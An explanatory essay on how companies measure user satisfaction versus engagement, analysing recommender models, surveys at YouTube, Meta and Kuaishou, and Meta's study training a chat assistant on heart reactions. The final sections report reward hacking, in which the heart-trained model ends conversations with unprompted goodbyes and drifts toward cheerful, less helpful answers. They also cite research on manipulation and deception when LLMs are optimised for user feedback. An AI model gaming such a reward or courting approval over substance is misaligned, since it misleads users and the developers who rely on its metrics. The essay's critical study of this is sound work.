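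If the company keeps adding pull to the original app, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8, when Mara watches six videos and her utility is zero. With any more pull, she stops opening the app, so the company sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse without warning.

Pull isn't always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down. If v is 3 + p for Mara, her utility rises slightly until p is about 0.29, then falls. Her sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.85, where her utility is zero, so maximising session length over-optimises a proxy for her utility.

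Sessions can also get longer at the user's expense even when she isn't acting on impulse, if items hold her interest for longer but are worth less. A long series of instructional videos may do this when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it either has more pull than the best content or holds her interest for longer but is worth less. Engagement is a good proxy if nothing on the platform has much pull and everything on it is worth about the same.

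To tell which situation it is in, a company needs evidence beyond session length. It could compare engagement with survey answers. It could also count how many people open the app at all, since longer sessions among fewer users suggest that the app is hard to stop using. Or it could insert a suggested break and see who leaves, because a break gives people who are merely hooked a chance to stop but makes little difference to those who are still interested.

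Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberating self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They acknowledge that this is a choice of perspective, and it won't suit every case. For example, someone who planned to spend the evening on her tax return may have been better off watching funny videos. They also assume that the user knows the average value of what she sees. Mara sent her application out of ignorance, not impulse, so a platform without temptations wouldn't have helped her.

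### Enrichment and temptation

Kleinberg and colleagues model how long a person stays. Anwar and colleagues model which item she picks, and they propose a way to estimate what she would gain from each one. In their model, every item has two values for a given user. Enrichment is the benefit she gets from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest choice score, and afterwards she may rate it:

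choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The weights c and f lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that f is larger than c, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75. A documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a cat video has 3 and 9. The choice scores are 3.5 for the documentary and 7.5 for the cat video, so the user watches the cat video. But the rating scores are 6.5 and 4.5, so she would rate the documentary higher.

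A company has to infer enrichment and temptation from choices and ratings. If it knew the weights and both scores for an item, it could solve two equations for the two unknowns, and for the documentary it would get an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2. But it doesn't know the weights, and it sees what people chose rather than their choice scores. Anwar and colleagues therefore describe each user and each item by a short list of numbers, then adjust these numbers and the weights until the predicted choices and ratings match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If people rated as impulsively as they chose, the ratings wouldn't help the company separate enrichment from temptation.

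Even with perfect estimates, a platform shouldn't always recommend the most enriching item, because the user may ignore it, as happened with the DVD. Anwar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best policy depends on what the user would otherwise do. If she would otherwise gamble online, a popular science show that keeps her watching does more good than a lecture she skips. If she ought to be revising for an exam, the platform should show her something dull enough that she goes back to revising. The platform therefore needs to know how enriching users' alternatives are, which Anwar and colleagues suggest it could learn from brief surveys.

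Anwar and colleagues tested the policy on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, and it produced more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks or ratings. When the alternatives off the platform were tempting but of low value, click-based recommendations did better than rating-based ones because they at least kept users away from something worse. A second test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers simulated the clicks and assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone. In both tests users chose as the model assumes, so the results support the method only if real people choose in roughly that way.

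### Return visits and habit

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer utility without asking for ratings at all. They start from the idea that people may come back soon after a session because something hooked them, but that they keep coming back in the long run only if the platform is useful to them. The timing of visits might then separate the two causes. They describe the rate at which a user opens the app at time t as follows:

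λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

Here μ is a baseline rate, and the sum runs over her past sessions, each at a time t′. Each session raises the rate through its pull, α₁, whose effect fades at speed β₁, and through its utility, α₂, whose effect fades at speed β₂. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the effect of pull fades faster.

In their simulations, β₁ is usually 4 and β₂ is 1. If a session has equal pull and utility, 0.25 each, pull adds 1 to the rate of visits right after the session and utility adds 0.25. One unit of time later, pull adds only about 0.02, while utility still adds about 0.09. Late returns are therefore mostly due to utility. If they tend to follow sessions with a certain kind of content, the platform should recommend more of that content.

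Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data can recover both effects. One condition is that what the platform shows at a given time doesn't depend on when the user visited before. This is hard to meet if recommendations change after every visit. Their experiments use artificial data generated from the same equation, so they test whether the method can find the two effects when both exist, but not whether both exist in real users.

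A larger problem is the name "utility". The method can separate an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but the timing of visits doesn't show that the slow effect is a benefit, because habits can also last. A man who opens an app on every train journey, whatever he saw the day before, barely distorts the estimates, because the baseline μ accounts for most of his habit. The estimates go wrong when some content builds habits better than other content. If a daily quiz with a streak counter brings people back for months, the method assigns the quiz a high utility, even if they would be glad to be rid of it. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, such as that of Parfit's addict.

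People can also return sooner after a bad answer than after a good one. Mara may not open the assistant for months if she gets her visa, but if the consulate refuses her, she may be back the same day to ask how to appeal, and the log will count that as a return visit. Return visits are better evidence of satisfaction where the need recurs and people could easily go elsewhere, as with a daily news app. Even there, to rule out habit, a company would have to ask people why they come back or run a trial in which some of them stop using the app.

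### The audit of Twitter's ranking

In all these models, what people engage with can differ from what they would say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit that *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. Around the time of the audit, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten types of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

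In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed is a useful baseline because it reflects people's own decisions about whom to follow. Participants went through all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and, as an item rating, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

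Twitter's ranking picked angrier tweets than the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much tweets in the chronological feed usually differ from one another. The tweets it picked were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

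Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Happiness rose by 0.12 and anger by 0.27. The researchers had predicted that happiness would rise and the other three emotions would fall, because companies test rankings for whether users come back, and the researchers assumed that people come back to what makes them feel good. The results are a reason to doubt that a ranking which keeps people coming back must make them feel good, though the audit didn't measure return visits.

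Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did. Yet participants in the audit rated the individual tweets it chose only 0.06 higher than those in the chronological feed, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Because participants slightly preferred Twitter's choices overall, the audit doesn't show that people dislike algorithmic feeds in general, but the preference is too small to give much support to the view that extra time on the platform means much greater satisfaction.

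Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had seen 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, and readers felt happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

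Twenty tweets are a small pool, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked about half of them, so a platform that ranked everything by stated preference might get different results. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The audit captured their feeds at one moment, so it can't show how using a different ranking for months would affect people.

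In a longer, more recent field experiment, researchers compared three feeds over two months, analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third gave less prominence to people who post extremely often, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. It cut people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform. This suggests that toxic posts can attract engagement without adding much to people's enjoyment, but the feed changed several things at once, and the constructive posts may have made up for any enjoyment lost with the toxic ones.

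## Writing and using satisfaction surveys

Logs record whether people watched a video but not whether they were glad they did, so many companies ask them. Each answer is an item rating. How much else a company can learn from the answers depends on what it asks, when it asks, and who responds.

Before surveying users, a company has to define "satisfaction" as something it can measure repeatedly. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* illustrates this step with timeliness, which a platform could define as having been posted within the last day. That definition captures nearly all of what timeliness means, but measures of satisfaction often record something different from what the company defined.

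### Definitions in textbooks and at YouTube

Diane Kelly's 2009 guide to evaluating search systems with users, which search engine researchers often cite, describes satisfaction as the fulfilment of a specified desire or goal. In that sense, the short list of visa documents didn't satisfy Mara. But if a researcher accepts this definition and then asks her at the end of the session how satisfied she is, she gives a high score. The researcher has defined satisfaction as the fulfilment of a desire but measured it with a rating on a survey item.

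Usability engineers distinguish satisfaction from performance. The International Organization for Standardization's usability standard, ISO (1998), distinguishes how far people achieve their goals, what resources they spend doing so, and how acceptable they find the product, and it calls only the last of these satisfaction. The revised standard, ISO (2018), divides satisfaction into physical, cognitive and emotional responses. The entry *satisfaction* in an online glossary of human–computer interaction mentions pleasure and perceived stress.

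An evaluator who followed the standard would make two measurements and record that the short list satisfied Mara but that she didn't achieve her goal. A company that reports only her satisfaction leaves out whether she achieved her goal, which is what she cared about.

In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, YouTube engineers Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) sorted the behaviours that the site's ranking system predicts into two groups. Engagement objectives include clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction objectives include likes, dismissals and ratings. They separated the two because someone can click on a video and end up not liking it. The system combines the predictions by weighted multiplication, and engineers tune the weights by hand to perform well on both kinds of objective.

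Clicks, likes and dismissals are all behaviour, but likes and dismissals are also item ratings. People usually dismiss a recommendation before they watch it, so they are rating its title and thumbnail rather than the video.

Zhao and colleagues used survey scores as the satisfaction metric in their live test. A new network design raised this metric by 3.07% over the baseline and time spent watching recommended videos by 0.45%. An older design of the same size raised them by 1.89% and 0.1%. The researchers were right not to judge the system only by the likes it had learned to predict. Still, "satisfaction" in this paper covers likes, dismissals and survey scores, and nobody checked any of them against what the viewers had wanted from the videos.

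### What different questions ask

The same viewing can get good or bad survey scores depending on the question. Suppose a woman opens a video app to find out how to fix a dripping tap, and the app shows her a video about a feud between two singers she follows. She watches all of it and laughs. If surveyed, she would say that she is satisfied with the video and that it matches her interests, but also that it wasn't worth her time and that she didn't get what she came for.

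| Question | What the viewer has to judge | Closest sense of satisfaction | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you satisfied with this video?" | The video, by any standard she likes | Felt satisfaction, if she answers while watching | She may be rating how well someone made the video |
| "Was this worth your time?" | The video against other uses of the time | Desire fulfilment, for her wants about how she spends her time | It depends on which alternatives come to mind |
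| "Does this match your interests?" | Whether the video fits her lasting tastes | None directly | A bad video on a favourite topic gets a yes |
| "Did you get what you came for?" | The result against her purpose | Desire fulfilment | She may be wrong about the result, or have had no purpose |

None of these questions suits every product. "Did you get what you came for?" works for someone with a leaking tap, but someone who opens an app out of boredom may not know how to answer. It also fails for Mara, who would answer yes because she wrongly believes her list is complete.

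Meta treats answers to a question about interests as a measure of satisfaction. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to two categories and train a small model to predict them from the main ranking model's predictions. Meta describes the small model's output as "the probability that a user is satisfied with a video", although the model was trained to predict whether the user will say that the video matches their interests.

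The survey did show that Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests were often wrong. Their precision was 48.3%, so when they marked a video as a match, users agreed less than half the time. The new model raised precision to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the videos that users called a match, up from 45.4%. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. These are good results for a model of interests, but they don't show that users were satisfied, because a keen chess player could confirm every match and still find most of the chess videos dull.

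In an image survey, Pinterest asked, "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?", and left the wording somewhat vague so that people would apply their own idea of quality. That is reasonable if the company wants a general verdict, but two people who both answer 4 may have judged different things. The question is limited to how the image looks, so the answers are unlikely to be mistaken for a measure of whether a pinned recipe worked.

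According to Arab News, one version of YouTube's survey had viewers rate a video from the past week as "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". Comparing the video with others they have seen helps to rank videos, but it makes it hard to tell whether videos are getting better overall. If every video on the site improved by the same amount, people who took the question literally would still call most of them about average. YouTube executives acknowledged another problem, which is that the system will recommend a film claiming the moon landing was faked more often if a viewer thinks it was among the best of her week. She may have enjoyed the film because she believed it, and the survey doesn't measure whether it is true.

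A company can also change the meaning of an answer after collecting it. YouTube says its recommendations aim to help people find videos they want to watch "and that will give them value". OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals* quotes a 2021 post in which Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, explains one measure of this value. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts everyone else's ratings.

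Suppose a viewer gives five stars to a two-minute video, four stars to a twenty-minute one and three stars to a thirty-minute one. Her valued watch time is 2 + 20 + 0 = 22 minutes. The measure excludes the half hour she thought mediocre, which plain watch time would count. But because the video she liked best was short, it contributes a tenth as much as the one she liked slightly less.

### Kuaishou's one-tap survey

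Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has gone further than most in building survey answers into its ranking model. Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe the system, EASQ, in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. While a video plays, the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen, and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears only after she has watched for at least 7 seconds or reached the halfway point, so that she has something to judge.

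Each answer is an item rating, often of a video the viewer hasn't finished. Li and colleagues say that the survey reflects people's "immediate experience quality", appealing to Kahneman's experienced utility, and that the question captures "holistic evaluations of content quality". But a viewer seven seconds into a one-minute joke may be enjoying herself and still be unable to judge the joke, because she hasn't heard the punchline. Her one answer also doesn't give Kahneman's quantity, which adds up her feelings over the entire video.

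Li and colleagues prefer this question to Meta's because they think questions about interests measure fairly long-term tastes, while a question about satisfaction measures the quality of a particular video. If they are right, Meta's label for its model is wrong.

The rule about when to ask also limits the survey to people who kept watching. Someone who swipes away from a long video after three seconds never sees the question, although she is probably among the least satisfied.

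The survey question appears on about 0.5% of views, and people answer it fewer than 2% of the times it appears, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

#### How the answers enter training

If Kuaishou's engineers simply mixed the answers in with everything else, each answer would compete with the behaviour from thousands of other views. EASQ instead gives the survey its own parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network changes as it learns. For a user and video described by the numbers x, the main network and a small add-on compute

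h = W₀x and a = BAx

W₀ is a large matrix, and B and A are narrow ones. Engineers call this kind of add-on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million parameters. An add-on of rank 8 would have only 16,000, half in B and half in A, so a small number of answers is more likely to be enough to train it.

The model then splits into two branches, one that ranks videos and learns from behaviour and one that learns from survey answers. Both take the sum h + a as input. Errors in predicting behaviour change the main network but not the add-on, while errors in predicting survey answers change the add-on but not the main network. The ranking branch can therefore use what the add-on has learned from the survey without overwriting it.

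The survey branch learns from pairs of videos that received different answers. It gives the better-rated video a score s⁺ and the other a score s⁻, and training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), as in the fitting of reward models. If s⁺ is 2 and s⁻ is 1, the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, it is about 1.31.

Another loss passes these preferences on to the ranking branch. Li and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation, a method of training language models on people's choices without a separate reward model. Writing y for the ranking branch's scores, it is

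L = −log σ(β[log(y⁺/s⁺) − log(y⁻/s⁻)]), with β = 0.1

Suppose the survey branch scores the two videos 0.6 and 0.3, but the ranking branch reverses their order, scoring them 0.4 and 0.5. The loss is then about 0.74. If training swaps the ranking branch's scores to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss drops to about 0.72. Only the ranking branch's scores change in this step, because the method holds the survey branch's scores fixed.

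Training minimises a weighted sum of these two losses and the loss for behaviour, and the app sorts videos by the ranking branch alone. The model therefore still learns mostly from behaviour. When Li and colleagues gave the preference loss too much weight, the system became worse at ranking videos in the order implied by people's survey answers. Behaviour evidently helps predict those answers, and the model needs it because the answers are so scarce.

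#### The seven-day test

Li and colleagues ran a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, using 5.1% of the traffic. They compared the existing ranking with the same ranking plus EASQ.

| Measure | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
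| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

The paper reports that the improvements are statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals. It also doesn't make clear whether the last two rows compare numbers or shares of answers. If they compare numbers, satisfied answers in the second part of the app grew more slowly than views did, so there were slightly fewer of them per video watched. Either way, satisfied answers rose relative to dissatisfied ones in both parts of the app.

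Another measure, "Q-rate", rose by 1.6% and 1.7%. Li and colleagues describe it as a ratio of positive and negative feedback, which fits the reported figures. In the first part of the app, 1.00929 / 0.99348 is about 1.016, almost exactly the reported rise. So Q-rate appears to restate the last two rows rather than measure the response rate, and the results don't show whether EASQ changed how many people answered.

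### Does agreement with behaviour validate a survey?

Before training on the survey answers, Li and colleagues compared them with users' behaviour. Users behaved less positively than their own average on videos where they tapped "dissatisfied", and more positively on videos where they tapped "satisfied". Li and colleagues conclude that the survey has convergent validity, the psychologists' term for agreement between different measures of related things, and that its answers are a reliable basis for training.

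The argument is close to circular. Kuaishou introduced the survey because behaviour is a proxy that the paper says can be "noisy or biased", so agreement with behaviour can't show that the survey corrects those errors. Suppose someone sees 100 videos and watches 60 to the end. In one survey, she reports being satisfied with exactly those 60. In another, she reports being satisfied with 45 of them and with 10 of the 40 she abandoned. Both surveys pass the check, but the first passes perfectly only because it repeats her behaviour, so it adds no information.

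The other survey could give the system new information, because its answers differ from her behaviour on 25 videos. She finished 15 that she said she wasn't satisfied with and abandoned 10 that she said she liked. These differences are the reason to run a survey, but the check doesn't show whether her answers correct the behavioural data or are mistakes. A company could find out more by asking her about the 25 videos again the next day, when she is no longer in the middle of watching.

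The check is still useful. A noisy proxy contains some information, and if the answers had no connection with behaviour, people would most likely be tapping the button by accident. Li and colleagues also compared each user with her own average, so their result doesn't just reflect enthusiastic people watching more and tapping "satisfied" more. They note that convergent validity requires the two measures to remain conceptually distinct. The check is good evidence that the survey measures something, but it gives no reason to think the survey measures satisfaction better than watch time does.

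Li and colleagues similarly conclude from the A/B test that the gains in watch time and time in the app indicate "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization". But watch time is one of the signals they set out to improve on, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session can lengthen while the user gets less out of it. Seven days is also a short time to observe sustained value.

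Their best defence is that EASQ added only survey information to the ranking, and dissatisfied answers fell while people watched more. If the new ranking had only made the videos harder to stop watching, one might expect more complaints. The result makes it more likely that viewers preferred the new selection, at least as they judged it while watching. The survey had no question about whether the extra time was well spent, so the result doesn't settle that. Meta reasons in much the same way about Reels. It describes engagement signals as noisy but lists higher engagement among the successes of its survey model.

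### Who answers

A well-worded survey can still give the wrong result if satisfied people are more likely to answer it. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Google researchers Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues report that response rates rose with satisfaction scores in a large recommender system where people answered about 2% of surveys. They suggest that people tend to respond only when they feel strongly about an item, and most of the answers they collect are favourable.

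In an invented example, an app shows its survey to 5,000 people who have just watched music videos and 5,000 who have just watched the news. Of the music viewers, 4,000 are satisfied, and 3% of both the satisfied and the dissatisfied answer. Of the news viewers, 2,000 are satisfied, and only 1% of both the satisfied and the dissatisfied answer. The true share of satisfied viewers is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. But the app receives 150 answers about music, 120 of them favourable, and 50 about news, 20 of them favourable, so 140 of the 200 answers, or 70%, are favourable.

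The usual correction, called inverse propensity weighting, is to weight each answer by one divided by the probability of getting it. A music viewer's answer stands for about 33 people because 3 in 100 respond, and a news viewer's answer stands for 100 because 1 in 100 responds. The 120 favourable answers about music then count as 4,000 people and the 20 about news as 2,000, which gives the correct 60%.

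The correction worked because satisfied and dissatisfied news viewers were equally likely to answer. If instead 1.5% of the satisfied viewers and about 0.67% of the dissatisfied ones answer, the app still receives 50 answers about news. The response rate is still 1%, so the weights don't change, but now 30 of the answers are favourable.

| | True share satisfied | Share among answers | Share after weighting |
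|---|---|---|---|
| News viewers equally likely to answer | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Satisfied news viewers likelier to answer | 60% | 75% | 70% |

Weighting removes only a third of the error in the second case. It can adjust for how seldom news viewers answer, but not for dissatisfied news viewers answering least of all, because the app has no satisfaction data for people who didn't answer.

Christakopoulou and colleagues use many features of the user, the item and the situation, such as the topic, the device and the time of day, rather than just two kinds of video. From these features, their neural network estimates both the survey score and the probability of a response. The better the features account for both satisfaction and the decision to answer, the less bias remains. The researchers also limit how large or small a weight can get, because a single answer from someone with a tiny predicted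 chance of responding could otherwise count for thousands of people and make the estimates unstable. They acknowledge that this limit leaves some bias in the estimates.

In a live test, ranking by the corrected predictions reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The reduction was much greater among people who rarely answered surveys, whose views the old model had underweighted. Unsatisfying engagement rose slightly among those who answered most often (2.6% to 4.8% of the time). This is roughly what one would expect if the old model had favored frequent responders at the expense of everyone else.

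The correction accounts for who answers the survey but doesn't establish what the answers mean. Christakopoulou and colleagues say they treat survey responses as the "ground truth" of satisfaction.

A/B tests don't solve the problem of who answers either, because the new version of the product can itself change who does, as Yildiz and colleagues (2019) point out in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*. Suppose 60% of people are satisfied with both the old version and the new one, and each version shows 10,000 surveys. With the old version, 2% of satisfied and dissatisfied people alike answer, so 60% of the answers are favourable. With the new version, 2.5% of satisfied people answer, while the rate for dissatisfied people stays at 2%. That gives 150 favourable answers and 80 unfavourable ones, so measured satisfaction rises to 65% although nobody is more satisfied. Yildiz and colleagues propose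 ways to adjust for this, and in their simulations the more complicated models didn't necessarily do better than simpler ones.

For Kuaishou's result, it would be useful to know the response rate in each group, because a small shift in who tapped the button could change satisfied answers by half a percent or one percent. Li and colleagues mention inverse propensity weighting in their review of earlier work, but they don't include such weights in the losses they use to train EASQ.

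Weighting also can't recover the views of people who never saw the video. A response's weight is one divided by the person's chance of being surveyed, which is undefined for people who had no chance. Fortune (2019) reported that loyal viewers typically press "like" and give glowing survey responses, especially for YouTube's stars, some of whom upload videos that critics and advertisers find troubling. If a thousand fans watch such a video and 900 call it one of the best of the week, the survey may describe those thousand people accurately. But a model that uses their answers to predict everyone else's may recommend the video to people who had deliberately avoided it.

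## Training chat assistants on thumbs and reaction buttons

Surveys reach few users, but nearly every chat assistant has buttons for rating an answer. Developers have a good reason to train on these ratings. In ordinary RLHF, paid annotators compare answers under guidelines written by researchers. An annotator may mark Mara's complete list down for its length because the guidelines favour short answers, and Mara has no say in them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of training serves preferences defined by researchers, while users have other goals and values.

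Companies also have commercial reasons to train on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback is free to collect and that making it more positive tends to increase use of the product. But they also see an advantage in using annotators, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, whereas a user's messages may reveal a lot about what she would like to hear.

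Users rate answers one at a time, but reward models usually learn from pairs. Han and colleagues tested whether this matters, using a public dataset of annotators' comparisons. They randomly kept one answer from each pair and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. In that test, though, annotators had judged every answer, whereas a company doesn't know whether a user who presses nothing has judged the answer at all.

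### From a heart to a reward model

In Meta's assistant, a user can press and hold an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages get one. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with "long-term satisfaction". They measured that satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

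Among users who had sent similar numbers of messages and image requests on their first day, a rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 30% of new users stay, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Odds 8% higher are about 0.46, which means 31.6% of users stay.

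Ten points is a very large difference for a button that people press on one message in a thousand. The correlation also doesn't show that answers that attract more hearts make people stay. People who are enthusiastic about chatbots may both leave more hearts and come back more often, whatever the assistant writes.

The reward model, which Meta calls P[Love], estimates the probability that an answer will get a heart. To train it, Han and colleagues collected a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% to provide enough of them for training. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart.

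In these data, a 0 means only that the user didn't leave a heart, though Han and colleagues describe it as negative feedback. The zeros include wrong answers, good answers to people who never use the button, and useful answers read in a hurry. If Mara never leaves hearts, the complete list and the incomplete one both get a 0.

P[Love] predicts hearts well. Given one message that received a heart and one that didn't, it scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. But they had not trained any of those versions directly to win hearts, so the test couldn't show whether the scores would stay as reliable once an assistant was trained to increase them.

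The researchers read the messages with hearts and found that many were encouraging, many closed a conversation warmly, and some were factual answers that seemed correct. The reward model learned to favor warmth but was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

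### What the heart reward changed

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three learned from a helpfulness reward model with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model with a weight of 0.3, both fitted to annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Each reward model had its own set of prompts.

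The researchers compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. The table shows the live results alongside scores on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | P[Love] weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Share of messages with a love reaction | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
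| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user may leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. After correcting for this, the larger increase would very likely still be distinguishable from zero, but the smaller one might not be.

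Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change none of the model's predictions but would shrink the 16% fall to about 2%. The difference of 0.25 between the averages is more informative. For two answers that far apart, the formula predicts that annotators would choose the more helpful one about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the version with a weight of 0.1. By this measure, the heart reward reduced helpfulness somewhat, but less than readers might assume from the 16% figure.

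The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Love reactions increased most in role play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. A visa applicant would therefore probably get a more cheerful list of documents, but the heart reward provided little incentive to make it more complete.

### Why the model kept saying goodbye

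People often leave a heart reaction as they end a conversation. Suppose Mara gets a useful list, thanks the assistant and receives a friendly farewell. She may put a heart on the farewell, even though it was the list that pleased her. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message.

A good conversation can lead to both a warm farewell and a heart, but ending a conversation early doesn't make it good. P[Love] captured only the correlation between farewells and hearts, so training the assistant to score highly on it made farewells more common, even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting. The version with a heart reward weight of 0.3 answered a series of gibberish messages with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also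 ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the version without the heart reward.

Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, raising a reward by exploiting a flaw in it rather than doing what the developers intended. It is a small, easily visible case of over-optimisation. They suggest replacing the weighted sum with a constraint that rewards hearts only when an answer is also helpful.

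However, the farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. Between weights of 0 and 0.3, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each extra farewell was twice as likely to get a heart as an average message, they added only about 2 of the 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone. It is harder to say whether that tone was a flaw, because a cheerful reply may be much of what a user seeking company wanted, but may only make a poor answer to a legal question easier to accept.

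### Where the Meta study says "satisfaction"

Han and colleagues state in their introduction that they use hearts as practical proxies and don't claim to optimise "ground-truth user satisfaction". They are less careful elsewhere. The table lists where they use the word "satisfaction" and what they measured, if anything, in each case.

| Place in the paper | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
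| Introduction | "user satisfaction" as an objective beside helpfulness and safety | The predicted probability of a heart |
| Overview of the method | "real user satisfaction", and a model that improves "user satisfaction" | Hearts, and the reward model fitted to them |
| Choice of signal | "long-term satisfaction" | Retention between days 8 and 14 |
| Uses of the reward model | "user satisfaction as measured by" love reactions | The share of messages with a heart |
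| Screening of new versions | "Love-related user satisfaction" | The average predicted probability of a heart |
| Summary of the reward model | "a solid proxy for user satisfaction" | The correlation between hearts and retention |
| Choice of weights | "user satisfaction" traded against helpfulness and safety | The average predicted probability of a heart |
| Review of earlier research | "user satisfaction reward" and "inferred satisfaction" | The predicted probability of a heart |
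| Conclusion | "long-term satisfaction metrics" | Retention, engagement and trust, as future targets |

Every measurement here is a count of hearts, a prediction of hearts or a record of return visits. Nobody asked users how they felt, whether they had gotten what they wanted or how their lives were going. The claim to optimise "real user satisfaction" is therefore inaccurate, although the disclaimer in the introduction is correct.

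Even if hearts do cause people to stay, the increase from 0.100% to 0.128% would raise retention only from 30% to about 30.005%, assuming the heart rate in the retention analysis counts hearts per message. Han and colleagues don't report retention for the three versions, and an effect that small would be nearly impossible to detect.

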